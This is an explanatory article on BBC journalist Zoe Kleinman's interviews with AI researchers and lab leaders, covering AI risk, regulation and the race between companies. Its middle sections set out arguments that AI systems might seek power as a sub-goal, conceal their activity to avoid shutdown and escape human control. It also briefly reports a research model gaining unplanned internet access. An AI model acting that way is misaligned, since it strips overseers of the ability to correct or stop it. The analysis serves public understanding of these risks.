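# Zoe Kleinman's BBC interviews with AI lab leaders, researchers and critics

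## Zoe Kleinman's role at the BBC and the record of her interviews

Zoe Kleinman is a British journalist and the technology editor of BBC News. Since 2023 she has interviewed people who build artificial intelligence (AI), study it or oversee it for governments. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies today's AI systems, and Sir Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The BBC released the interviews as news articles, video clips and radio programmes, and other outlets quoted short phrases from them.

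The BBC created the post of technology editor in 2021, and Kleinman was the first to hold it. Ahmed (2021), in *BBC News appoints Kleinman tech editor*, listed her earlier BBC jobs: technology reporter, features editor, web producer and radio presenter. She joined the BBC in 2003 and was a senior technology reporter from 2009, according to *Zoe Kleinman*, a profile by Speakers Associates, an agency that hires her out for events. A second agency profile, JLA's *Zoe Kleinman*, gives her title as "Technology and AI Editor" in the text but "Technology Editor" in the heading. The BBC was still using the shorter title in February 2026.

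At the BBC, an editor with a named subject is a senior reporter who also explains that subject on air, whereas in most newsrooms an editor assigns and corrects other people's stories. Kleinman therefore interviews AI executives and also tells the audience what to make of their industry. In January 2026 she was a guest on the radio programme *Business Daily*, giving her predictions for the AI boom in the BBC's *How might tech shape our world in 2026?* (2026). In May 2026 she argued in a bylined analysis for the BBC (2026) that the AI industry was the real winner of the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

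Her radio interviews air on the BBC World Service, the corporation's international network. They range from items on *Tech Life*, a technology magazine programme, to full editions of *The Interview*, which run to about 23 minutes. For *Tech Life*, she interviewed Microsoft's head of quantum computing.

### Which interviews are hers

Crediting an interview to Kleinman takes some care because the BBC tends to credit interviews to itself. In its articles, people "told the BBC" something, and the reporter's name appears in a byline or under a photograph, where it is easily lost when the article is copied. Fortune (2023) attributed Bengio's remarks to an interview with the BBC. Malay Mail's *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026) took Hassabis's remarks from a Turkish news agency, which cited the BBC.

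The Hassabis interview is the easiest to attribute to Kleinman. She shares the byline of *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss* with Philippa Wain, a technology producer, and a photograph shows Hassabis talking to Kleinman at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The BBC's video version of the story (2026) has the same title.

Her conversation with Sam Liang, chief executive of the transcription company Otter.ai, is just as well documented. The episode list that accompanies the BBC's *Neil Lawrence* (2024), an older edition of *The Interview* with a different presenter, names Kleinman as presenter of the Liang edition. The evidence for a 2023 interview with Ian Hogarth, whom the British government had just put in charge of its AI Foundation Model Taskforce, comes from a trade publication. Advanced Television's *BBC News launches AI focus* (2023) describes him talking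 to Kleinman at the start of a week of BBC programming on AI.

Kleinman's role in the Bengio interview is slightly less certain. Saved versions of the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* have no byline, but they end with an invitation to follow Zoe Kleinman on Twitter. BBC reporters ended their own stories that way at the time, so she almost certainly wrote it and probably asked the questions. Bengio gives the article's date as 31 May 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay in which he objects to the headline.

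It is unclear who at the BBC interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the same field as Bengio, as he left Google. The BBC's stored copy of *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* has no byline and identifies the questioner only as "the BBC". A BBC video page dates the conversation to a Monday, which must be 1 May 2023, since New Zealand's public broadcaster republished the article the next day as RNZ's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023). The programme notes for the BBC's *AI ‘godfather’ warns of danger ahead* (2023), which covered the interview on the World Service on 2 May, do not name an interviewer either. Later citations of the article usually credit it to Kleinman and Chris Vallance, another BBC technology reporter, which is a fair reason to treat it as partly hers. Even so, the interviewer could have been Kleinman,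 Vallance or a colleague in radio.

| Date | Interviewee and position at the time | Outlet and form | Co-author | Occasion | Grounds for crediting Kleinman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, departing Google researcher | BBC News article and video clip; World Service radio | Chris Vallance, in later citations | His resignation from Google | Later citations of the article; interviewer unconfirmed |
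| 31 May 2023 (publication) | Yoshua Bengio, professor in Montreal | BBC News article and video clip | None named | Experts' warning that AI could lead to human extinction | Sign-off at the end of the article |
| Week of 17 July 2023 | Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce | BBC News | None named | BBC week of AI coverage | Advanced Television |
| 20 February 2026 (publication) | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | BBC News article and video | Philippa Wain | AI Impact Summit, Delhi | Byline and photograph |
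| 3 May 2026 | Sam Liang, chief executive of Otter.ai | World Service, *The Interview* | None; Farhana Haider produced | Regular edition | Presenter credit |

The gap of two and a half years in the middle of the table does not mean that she did no interviews in that time. Speakers Associates also credits her with on-the-record interviews with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Tim Cook of Apple and two serving British prime ministers, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. Sunak's took place at the AI summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Starmer took office only in July 2024, so at least those two fall in the gap. These interviews are plausible, but the agency is selling her services and gives dates for almost none of them, so each is left out of the table until a BBC page for it is found.

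Her colleagues conducted several well-known BBC interviews on AI. James Copnall interviewed Bengio in June 2025 for the BBC's *Yoshua Bengio* (2025), which is easy to confuse with Kleinman's 2023 interview. In January 2026, Amol Rajan presented the BBC's *Mustafa Suleyman, Artificial Intelligence pioneer* (2026), an interview with the head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman also spoke to the BBC during its AI week in 2023, but Advanced Television did not name the interviewer. The 2026 interview with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was for the television programme *Newsnight*. Islam and Hays wrote about it in *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*.

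### What the published interviews leave out

BBC news articles about Kleinman's interviews include few of her questions. They consist mainly of answers, which reporters cut up and arrange by topic. Kleinman and Wain report one question to Hassabis, whether he had the power to slow the technology down so that experts had more time to work on its problems. The Hinton article also has one, a request to expand on a remark he had made to the *New York Times*, and the Bengio article has none.

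This matters because an executive who raises a danger unprompted is telling the public something different from one who agrees, when pressed, that it exists, and the two look identical in print. Readers can't tell from the text, for example, whether Bengio came up with the word "lost" or accepted it from his interviewer.

Much of the rest is paraphrase. Hassabis told the BBC that there were two main threats from AI. The article puts the first, "bad actors", in quotation marks, but not the second, losing control of systems as they grow more powerful. He very likely said something close to the second, but the wording is Kleinman and Wain's, so it would be inaccurate to quote it as his.

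The recordings are only a partial record of the interviews. The BBC made video clips from the Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis interviews, but these are excerpts that a producer chose. The exception in the table is the edition with Liang, a conversation of 22 minutes and 39 seconds in which listeners can hear the questions. BBC articles can also change after publication, so two people quoting the same article may have read different texts. News Sniffer, a website that stores successive versions of news stories, logged nine changes to the Bengio article, and one of the later versions included a video that the BBC had added.

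### The terms the interviewees use

The press calls Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun the "godfathers" of AI. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique of training large networks of simple computing units on examples. Fortune traces the nickname to 2019, when they received the award. The nickname honours their past research and does not imply that they agree about the future. Fortune presented all three as warning the industry to slow down, but on the same day the BBC reported LeCun's view that apocalyptic warnings were overblown.

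Two kinds of danger come up repeatedly in Kleinman's interviews. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with AI, and interviewees usually call these people "bad actors". Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of ways humanity might die out, gives the reasoning behind the second danger. If a highly capable system has goals that do not fully match human ones, human oversight becomes an obstacle to those goals, and the system may find a way round it out of indifference rather than malice. A sub-goal is an aim that a system adopts because it helps with another aim, such as gaining power in order to finish a task.

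Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, though definitions vary and the BBC has used the term loosely. Its Hinton article described AGI as something that "can be trained to do a number of things within a remit" and gave OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as an example of its rise. ChatGPT in May 2023 fell well short of the usual definition, so readers who took the article literally would have thought that AGI was already arriving.

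"Smart regulation" is Hassabis's phrase for rules aimed at what he calls the real risks of AI. It has no settled meaning outside his use.

### Kleinman's own views on AI

Kleinman mostly keeps her opinions out of her write-ups, but she has given them at length elsewhere. The journalist Kate Bevan interviewed her for *AI Interrogator* (2024), a podcast from the Infosys Knowledge Institute, the research arm of an Indian technology company. They recorded the interview about a month after the Bletchley Park summit, where governments and AI companies discussed the technology's dangers.

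Kleinman said of AI hype that "the gravy train is in full swing". Start-up founders kept sending her pitches for AI products, and she began asking them what in the product was actually artificial intelligence. Nine times out of ten, she said, she heard nothing back. She also saw some very big companies do the opposite and say as little as they could about the AI they were building. She didn't dismiss the technology, though. She told Bevan that she had been watching robots do things badly since about 2009, and that they were now doing them a lot less badly.

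Bevan asked whether the world had the regulation to cope. "Absolutely not," Kleinman answered. She pointed to social media companies, which had asked politicians to leave them alone, promised to regulate themselves and repeatedly failed to. She thought lawmakers had learned from this how hard technology is to regulate, and she gave members of the US Congress some credit for admitting, when Altman testified, that they might not be up to the job. It also frightened her to hear this from the people in charge. She advised them to call in someone like Altman and learn the subject before the public hearing rather than during it. She also found it contradictory that each country was hurrying to write its own rules while more and more people wanted a single global regulator modelled on the United Nations.

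She thought that the British government had "pulled off" the summit, but doubted that its joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, amounted to much. Everyone there agreed that AI was potentially threatening, but they disagreed about which threat came first. She did not rule out the "killer robot scenario", but she put the effect on jobs ahead of it because she would worry more about being unable to feed her children next week.

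She also complained that the summit had ignored data. The organisers told her that international agreement on data was too difficult, but she thought this was a poor excuse because the quality of an AI system depends on the material it learns from. She declared an interest, as the BBC is among the publishers trying to stop AI companies from taking their journalism for free.

She also worried that a few rich American companies would hold all the power, as they had with social media. The founder of a two-person business in Northern Ireland had told her about waiting five months for a grant to buy one GPU, the specialised chip that AI systems run on. Kleinman said Musk had bought 5,000 that same week.

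Bevan's last question was whether AI would kill everyone. "I hope not," Kleinman said. She added that the technology is only as good as its users, and that if anything destroys humanity, it will probably be humanity itself. She was more worried about misuse than about loss of control, and more worried about jobs than about either. What little evidence there is suggests that her interviews had a different emphasis. The one question that she and Wain report asking Hassabis, two years later, was about slowing AI down, which people who fear loss of control tend to call for.

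## What interviewees said about the dangers of AI

Hassabis told Kleinman that the main threats were misuse and loss of control. Nearly three years earlier, in May 2023, he, Hinton and Bengio had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*.

Misuse and loss of control call for different defences, which sometimes conflict. A perfectly obedient AI system would remove the risk of losing control, but it would also be an ideal tool for a terrorist. If its makers train it to refuse harmful orders, it will sometimes disobey people, so it needs to judge correctly when to refuse.

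Public warnings often blur the line between people misusing AI and AI acting against its makers' wishes. The BBC listed four disaster scenarios from the website of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement: people using drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons, misinformation undermining collective decisions, regimes using AI for surveillance and censorship, and people growing dependent on machines. Most of these are misuse, and none clearly involves a system acting against its makers' wishes.

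Bengio told the BBC that month that the military, terrorists or somebody "very angry, psychotic" might ask an AI system to do something very bad. He then said that systems smarter than people would be hard to stop, which applies whether or not anyone is directing them.

Bengio is more careful in his own *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he supposes that within ten years a midsize company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI system. Someone might then deliberately order it to do something catastrophic. Or someone might, perhaps only through carelessness, give it instructions that make it autonomous and "dangerously misaligned", meaning that it pursues aims people do not share, such as preserving itself. So misuse is one way of losing control, and the one Hinton described to the BBC.

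### Hinton's argument from shared knowledge

Hinton told the BBC that he had come to see digital intelligence as very different from the human kind. His reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many copies of a digital system can run with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network responds.
2. Each copy can learn separately.
3. The copies can share what they learn instantly.
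4. Therefore every copy gains what any one of them learns, and the system can come to know far more than any person.

He compared this to 10,000 people who automatically knew whatever one of them had learnt. People can't do that, because a teacher has to put knowledge into words and each pupil has to learn it separately.

The first premise is an ordinary fact about software. The second and third are true of training, when developers run many copies of a model on different batches of text and combine the resulting changes to the weights. They are much less true of a chatbot in use, because its weights normally stay fixed after release and it doesn't learn from conversations until its makers train it again. In December 2025 Hassabis still counted continual learning, the ability to learn at every moment, among the abilities that AI lacked (Bouchard, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis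 on what's still needed for AGI*). "Instantly" was therefore too strong, but the conclusion still holds because it needs only the sharing that happens in training. Hinton pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, already had far more general knowledge than any one person.

Hinton's conclusion points to a danger only if the system can also reason well enough to act on its knowledge, and either the system or its user has a harmful goal. Knowledge alone is not dangerous, just as a good library is not dangerous because it holds more than any of its readers know.

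In May 2023, Hinton said that GPT-4 could do simple reasoning, though not as well as a person, and that he expected quick improvement. His forecast about reasoning was right. By late 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In the case of misuse, some people already have the harmful aim. A system with expert knowledge of chemistry could let a poisoner act without recruiting a chemist. For loss of control, the aim has to come from somewhere else, and Hinton's other argument is about where.

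### Sub-goals and the pursuit of power

When the BBC asked Hinton to expand on a remark about "bad actors", he imagined Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own sub-goals. He warned that such robots might eventually create the sub-goal "I need to get more power". He called this a nightmare scenario, but he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks in the short term.

The argument starts with a system that has a goal and some freedom to choose how to pursue it. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that is good at choosing steps towards its goal may seek power. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* lists money, political power and social influence as examples of what such a system might pursue. Bengio also writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an autonomous system's own goals may be sub-goals of the ones people gave it.

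If Hinton is right, an AI system could seek power without hating anyone or having any ambition. That is a good answer to LeCun, who told a press event in Paris in June 2023 that the fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). LeCun's objection works against film robots that resent their owners, but Hinton's robots would seek power because their job required it.

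The argument is less convincing about how often AI systems would seek power. Power is useful for most goals, but it's rarely the easiest way to achieve them. An agent booking a flight needs a credit card, not political power. Seeking power takes time and attracts attention, and developers can train systems not to do it. The incentive should be strongest when the goal is open-ended and the system has a lot of freedom. Even then, people are in danger only if the system gains power at their expense and they fail to stop it.

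Putin is an odd example for Hinton to use, because the argument doesn't depend on his malice. A well-meaning company could give its system the same freedom, and robots that sought power for themselves would be a problem for Putin too. Hinton was answering a question about bad actors, which is probably why his argument about loss of control sounded like one about misuse.

### Whether people could stop such a system

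Bengio told the BBC that people would probably have a hard time stopping a system smarter than they are, which completes Hinton's argument. LeCun disagrees, but on a narrower point than press accounts of feuding "godfathers" suggest. He told the Paris event that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He didn't think this would put them beyond control.

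LeCun does not appear to have given Kleinman an interview for these stories. The BBC report on the extinction statement links his view that the warnings are overblown to a tweet in which he wrote that AI researchers mostly react to "prophecies of doom" by face-palming. His colleagues' reactions are a weak argument for that view, and he gave better arguments in Paris.

One of LeCun's arguments was that an AI system will always run in a data centre "somewhere with an off switch". This has some force, because computers need electricity and chips, which people own, and intelligence does not give anyone control over them. But an off switch works only if somebody knows when to press it and is willing to. If a system conceals what it is doing, people won't know when to switch it off, and if it runs a hospital, they may be unwilling to. Hinton's first premise raises another problem, because a system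 that can be in many places at once has many switches. Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web, told the BBC in 2025 that people must be able to switch off an AI smarter than they are, which LeCun assumed they could do.

LeCun also said that if a system turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". That assumes its makers find out in time and their rivals hold back too. Hinton doubted that rivals would hold back, because of competition with China.

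Third, he compared AI to the turbojet. Taylor reported him as saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented it, yet engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. That is a fair reason not to judge a machine before anyone has designed it. However, engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying the ones that failed. The same method will work for AI if its early failures are small enough to learn from, which Hinton and Bengio doubt.

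Bengio and Hinton's argument also has a gap. A rogue system would face governments and companies with their own AI systems, which might be equally capable and could be copied just as easily. Neither man explained to the BBC why the rogue system would win.

### The "doom prepping" feature and the case against AGI

Kleinman gave the sceptics much more space in the BBC's October 2025 article *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* The BBC's stored copy has no byline, but AlterNet, an American news site, names her as the author. She began with the shelters that some technology billionaires are said to be building and wondered whether they were preparing for something the public did not know about.

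The shelters are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the underground space at his Hawaiian compound was "like a basement". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has claimed that about half of the super-rich have some form of "apocalypse insurance", but fear of war or climate change would explain that just as well. The only direct link to AI comes from the journalist Karen Hao, whose book reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. The remark reflects Sutskever's state of mind but is little evidence that AGI would be dangerous.

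The people Kleinman interviewed were mostly doubters. She spoke by phone to Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton University, and could "almost hear the eye-roll". Vince Lynch, chief executive of the Californian company IV.AI, said "I really don't know" when asked whether AGI would ever arrive, and Kleinman noted his long pause. She almost certainly also interviewed Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Babak Hodjat, chief technology officer of the technology firm Cognizant, since she quotes them without citing another source. Her quotations from Altman and Musk come from earlier statements.

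Lawrence made the most radical objection. He considers AGI as absurd as an "Artificial General Vehicle". He flew to Kenya in an Airbus, drives to the university and walks to the cafeteria, and no single vehicle could make all three trips. In his view, the right tool depends on the job, so no tool is right in general.

The best reply is that a general intelligence does not have to be the best at everything. Hassabis has answered similar arguments by saying that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that human brains are "extremely general", according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Lawrence's example supports Hassabis. The aeroplane and the car are specialised, but people who talk about AGI mean something like the traveller, who chose each vehicle for its journey and could have learned to fly the plane.

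Lawrence has a stronger case if he is objecting to the idea of AGI as an endpoint. LeCun and his co-authors also argue that the usual definitions of AGI are either impossible to measure or inconsistent. But neither danger depends on reaching AGI. Someone designing a chemical weapon needs a system that is good at chemistry, and people could lose control of a system that is still very bad at many things they do easily.

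Hall complained that the companies "move the goalposts all the time". They do, though not always in the direction she implied, since the standard for AGI has risen as the systems have improved. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago.

Hall also told Kleinman that AI was "nowhere near" human intelligence. Three months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said current AI was "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). They differed over how soon that would change, since Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. When he described a loss of control to Kleinman a month after Davos, he was mainly worried about future systems.

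Hodjat gave the most specific reasons for doubt. He said that learning scientists had found life on another planet would change how a person sees the world from then on, whereas a language model knows it only for as long as someone keeps repeating it. He added that these models don't quite know what they know. The first point is the gap in continual learning that Hassabis also acknowledges, and it is a real difference from human intelligence. It is less reassuring about danger, because a system that doesn't retain what it learns can still do a lot of damage within hours.

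The feature also compares the brain's 86 billion neurons and 600 trillion synapses with the smaller numbers in artificial networks, and concludes that the brain "still wins". Counting parts is a poor way to compare them, because by Hinton's account GPT-4 had already overtaken people in general knowledge.

Lynch suspected a sales pitch, since investors want to fund whoever is building "the smartest thing that's ever existed". That is a good reason to discount what Altman says about AGI, but a weaker reason to doubt Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who had left Google before he gave his warning.

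### Disputes about probability and disputes about priority

Some sceptics of the warnings, like LeCun, think that catastrophe is very unlikely. Others think that the harm AI is already doing to people should be dealt with first, however likely catastrophe is.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that some researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and others far higher. The BBC's article on Bengio includes Musk among the worried, although he put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at "close to zero". All of these figures are judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on.

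Hinton's argument helps to explain why they differ so much, because it has several steps, and fairly modest disagreements about each one multiply into a very large disagreement about the result. Catastrophe requires, roughly, that systems become capable enough, that they seek power, that they do so at people's expense and that nobody stops them. Someone who gives each of these four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with about 6% overall, while someone who gives each step 80% ends up with 41%.

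LeCun's low estimate rests partly on his doubts about the first step, reaching human-level intelligence. In April 2026 he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to it, according to Brown University (2026). A month later, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". Vinyals, by contrast, said that today's models were strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning was becoming more general, as The Decoder reported. LeCun also told people to ignore the chief executives of AI companies because they have products to sell, though his own company, AMI Labs, is building systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in other companies' systems. His argument about the off switch concerns a later step and doesn't depend on these claims.

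Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, says in the BBC article on Bengio that society should focus on biased AI, predictive policing and chatbots that spread misinformation, which are "very concrete harms", rather than on a "hypothetical" risk of destruction. The article repeatedly says that Bengio told the BBC his views but does not say this of Luccioni, so there are no grounds for counting her among Kleinman's interviewees. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, summarised a TED talk in which she made the same case, citing carbon emissions, copyright infringement and biased information.

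Predictive policing is an example of what she means by a concrete danger, because its victims can be found and counted today. The software uses past police records to forecast where crime will happen. If officers have made most of their arrests in one neighbourhood, it sends them back there, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast.

Those who fear extinction reply that it would be so bad that it "dwarfs" every other problem, as AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) summarizes their view. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Luccioni's word "hypothetical" does not answer this, because people also insure against house fires that may never happen. A better answer is that nobody knows whether the probability is 1% or 0.001%, or whether work done now would reduce it, while work on biased software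 would certainly help someone.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a "rogue human" equipped with AI is likely to be able to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. On this view, misuse comes first even for people who take loss of control seriously. Newport, a sceptic about superintelligence, likewise expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in the near future, and still finds that worrying.

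Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, combined the two kinds of objection. He had told the BBC that AI was nowhere near capable enough for the disaster scenarios, and that they had therefore distracted attention from more immediate harms. He was judging the AI of 2023, and systems are now far more capable, so his conclusion about which harms to prioritise needs a new defence. Luccioni's conclusion doesn't depend on how capable the newest models are, because biased software harms people either way.

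Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the BBC that people should not set present and future risks against each other, since work on today's problems can help with later ones. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, similarly places extreme and ordinary risks on the same spectrum. They have a point, though the risks overlap only partly. When a chatbot spreads falsehoods that its makers tried to prevent, that is both the kind of misinformation Luccioni worries about and a small failure of control. Research into why a model ignores its instructions could help people worried about either kind of risk, but it would not help someone whom the police keep stopping because of software that works as its makers intended.

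## What interviewees said about regulation, the pace of development and jobs

Bengio wanted governments to treat AI companies the way they treat other makers of dangerous products. In May 2023 he made these proposals to the BBC:

- Every company that builds powerful AI products should have to register.
- Governments should track what the companies are doing and be able to audit them.
- People who work closely with the systems should have ethical training and "a kind of certification". Computer scientists don't usually get that training, he said.
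- Militaries should not have AI powers.

The BBC paraphrased Bengio's last proposal, so it is unclear whether he meant weapons that choose their own targets or every military use of AI, including ordering spare parts. He was clearer about tracking and audits, which he called "just the minimum thing we do" for industries such as aeroplanes, cars and pharmaceuticals.

Regulators do much more than that in those industries. A company can't sell a new medicine or airliner until a regulator approves it. American car makers certify their own cars, but the government can order a recall. Bengio's list has no approval step, so a company could register, undergo audits and still release whatever it liked. His comparison therefore supports stricter rules than he asked for.

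The comparison is weaker on how an audit would work. Aircraft inspectors check planes against standards that engineers have developed over decades, partly from crash investigations. AI has no comparable standards, so an auditor would first have to decide what counts as a failure.

### How much of Bengio's list is now law

American states have enacted parts of the first two proposals. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers of the most advanced AI, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has required such frameworks since January 2026 but allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois is the first state to require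 annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Bengio wanted all companies building powerful AI to register, but these laws target the largest. Targeting the largest is sensible while only rich companies can afford to train the best models. It would fail if a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman system, a future Bengio described in his FAQ. The penalties are also light. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold.

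He also wanted governments to be able to audit the companies. Illinois instead gives that job to independent auditors, who may well know more about AI than civil servants do. But if they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework will pass.

These laws mainly place duties on companies, so there is still no equivalent of a pilot's licence for AI engineers. State legislatures have no say over what the armed forces buy. The closest step to Bengio's military proposal came in November 2026, when governments at a UN arms conference agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

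Congress has passed none of the main federal AI bills. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Bengio's list does not include this step, which would do the most to make AI regulation resemble the regulation of medicines.

### Hassabis's "smart regulation" and the American refusal

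Hassabis asked for much less when Kleinman met him in Delhi in February 2026. Kleinman and Wain reported that he wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks", "robust guardrails" against the most serious threats from autonomous systems, and urgent research into those threats. They did not report who he thought should write the rules, which systems the rules should cover, what a company would have to do, or what would happen if it didn't.

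Few people would oppose the "smart regulation" Hassabis called for, but the phrase is too vague for anyone to check whether a company has complied, as they easily could with a duty to register. Hassabis may have said more than the article had room for, and he did give one reason for caution about detailed rules, which was that keeping up with the pace of AI was "the hard thing" for regulators. That is a real difficulty, but mainly for rules that specify a technique. A duty to register or to report accidents doesn't go out of date when the models improve.

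Many of the politicians and executives at the summit wanted more global governance. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said countries had to work together to benefit from AI, and Altman called for "urgent regulation". David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said safety was not up to technology companies alone. But Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control".

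His refusal was no surprise, since Kleinman had reported in late 2025 that President Trump was urging the industry to advance rapidly rather than cautiously. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, discouraged the word "safety" because "it makes us sound like we're afraid". Her article, *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*, was mainly about Jensen Huang, who told the BBC that King Charles had handed him a copy of the King's speech on AI risks for the Bletchley Park summit. Kleinman has the only byline, which supports her agency's claim that she has interviewed Huang.

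Kratsios and Hassabis did not strictly contradict each other, because Kratsios rejected global governance and Hassabis did not specify that his rules should be global. National rules could satisfy both men, but they would do little about the problem Hassabis raised when Kleinman asked him about speed.

### Why one company or country won't slow down alone

Asked whether he could slow AI down, Hassabis replied that Google DeepMind had an important role but was "only one player in the ecosystem". Behind that answer is a familiar argument about collective action:

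1. Several companies are competing to build the most capable systems.
2. If one of them slows down, the others carry on, so the danger hardly falls.
3. The company that slowed loses customers, staff and influence, perhaps to a less careful rival.
4. Therefore no company slows down alone, even if all of them would prefer that everybody did.

Hinton had applied the same reasoning to countries in 2023. He told the BBC that if all American developers stopped work on AI, China "would just get a big lead". He also didn't want to stop because of the benefits he expected. He said he was an expert on the science, not on policy, and that governments were responsible for making sure AI did not go "rogue".

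Bengio disagreed with Hinton about pausing. In March 2023 Bengio and Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more advanced than those then available. The BBC later reported that Hinton had signed "the same warnings" as Bengio. Both men signed the extinction statement, but signing the pause letter would be hard to reconcile with what Hinton had told the BBC.

The argument's strength depends on what a company stands to gain by racing. Suppose two labs each score racing while the other slows as 4, both slowing as 3, both racing as 2, and slowing while the other races as 1. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when both slowing would have given them 3.

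But a lab that races alone can lose control of its own system, which Hassabis counts as one of the two main threats. If that fear cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each lab does best by slowing down, provided it trusts the other to do the same. The labs then have to find a way to check on each other, which is much easier than changing what they want. Hassabis's answer is therefore a weaker excuse for inaction the more seriously he takes loss of control.

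"Only one player" is true but incomplete, because a player can propose new rules to the others or ask a government to impose them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

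The proposal soon raised the question of how to measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate and published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit that companies can game would not give them the trust they need. They have not yet reached an agreement.

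Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, is more critical of companies that want everyone to slow down. After Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 on the benefits of slowing AI development, he said that anyone who thinks the world needs a treaty to do this should slow down themselves, according to Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026). He called such warnings hypocritical. They aren't necessarily, since a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. The criticism would be fair if a company publicly called for joint limits and then opposed every workable version of them.

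Smith is right that companies have some freedom to act alone. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It was still among the leading companies two months later, which is evidence that a company can stop for eleven days to fix a specific fault and keep its position, but not that it could do so after stopping for a year.

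### How far China was behind

Hinton's argument also depends on the size of the American lead. Hassabis told Kleinman that the United States and the West were "slightly" ahead and that it could be "only a matter of months" before China caught up. If the lead is six months, the United States would still be ahead after a three-month American pause, but a year's pause would put China six months ahead. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, which would have erased a lead of that size. This assumes that Chinese companies would keep working at the same speed during a pause. If they learn partly from American models and research, they would slow down too.

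In December 2026, ten months after the interview, the strongest models available to the public came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Hassabis was about right if he meant the size of the gap, but too early if he was predicting when it would close, because the American companies also kept improving their models.

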